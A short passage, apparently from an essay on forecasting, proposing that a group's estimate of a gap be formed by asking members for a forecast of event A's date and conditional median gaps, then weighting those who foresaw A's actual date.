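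A better way to estimate the gap from a group would be to ask each person for a forecast of A's date and for their median gap if A comes early and if it comes late. When A arrives, readers can give more weight to the people who had thought that date likely, and use the gaps those people gave for it. The group's estimate would then include both the correlation that members expect between A's date and the gap, and the correlation that comes from their disagreement. Readers could also see how much each one changed the estimate.
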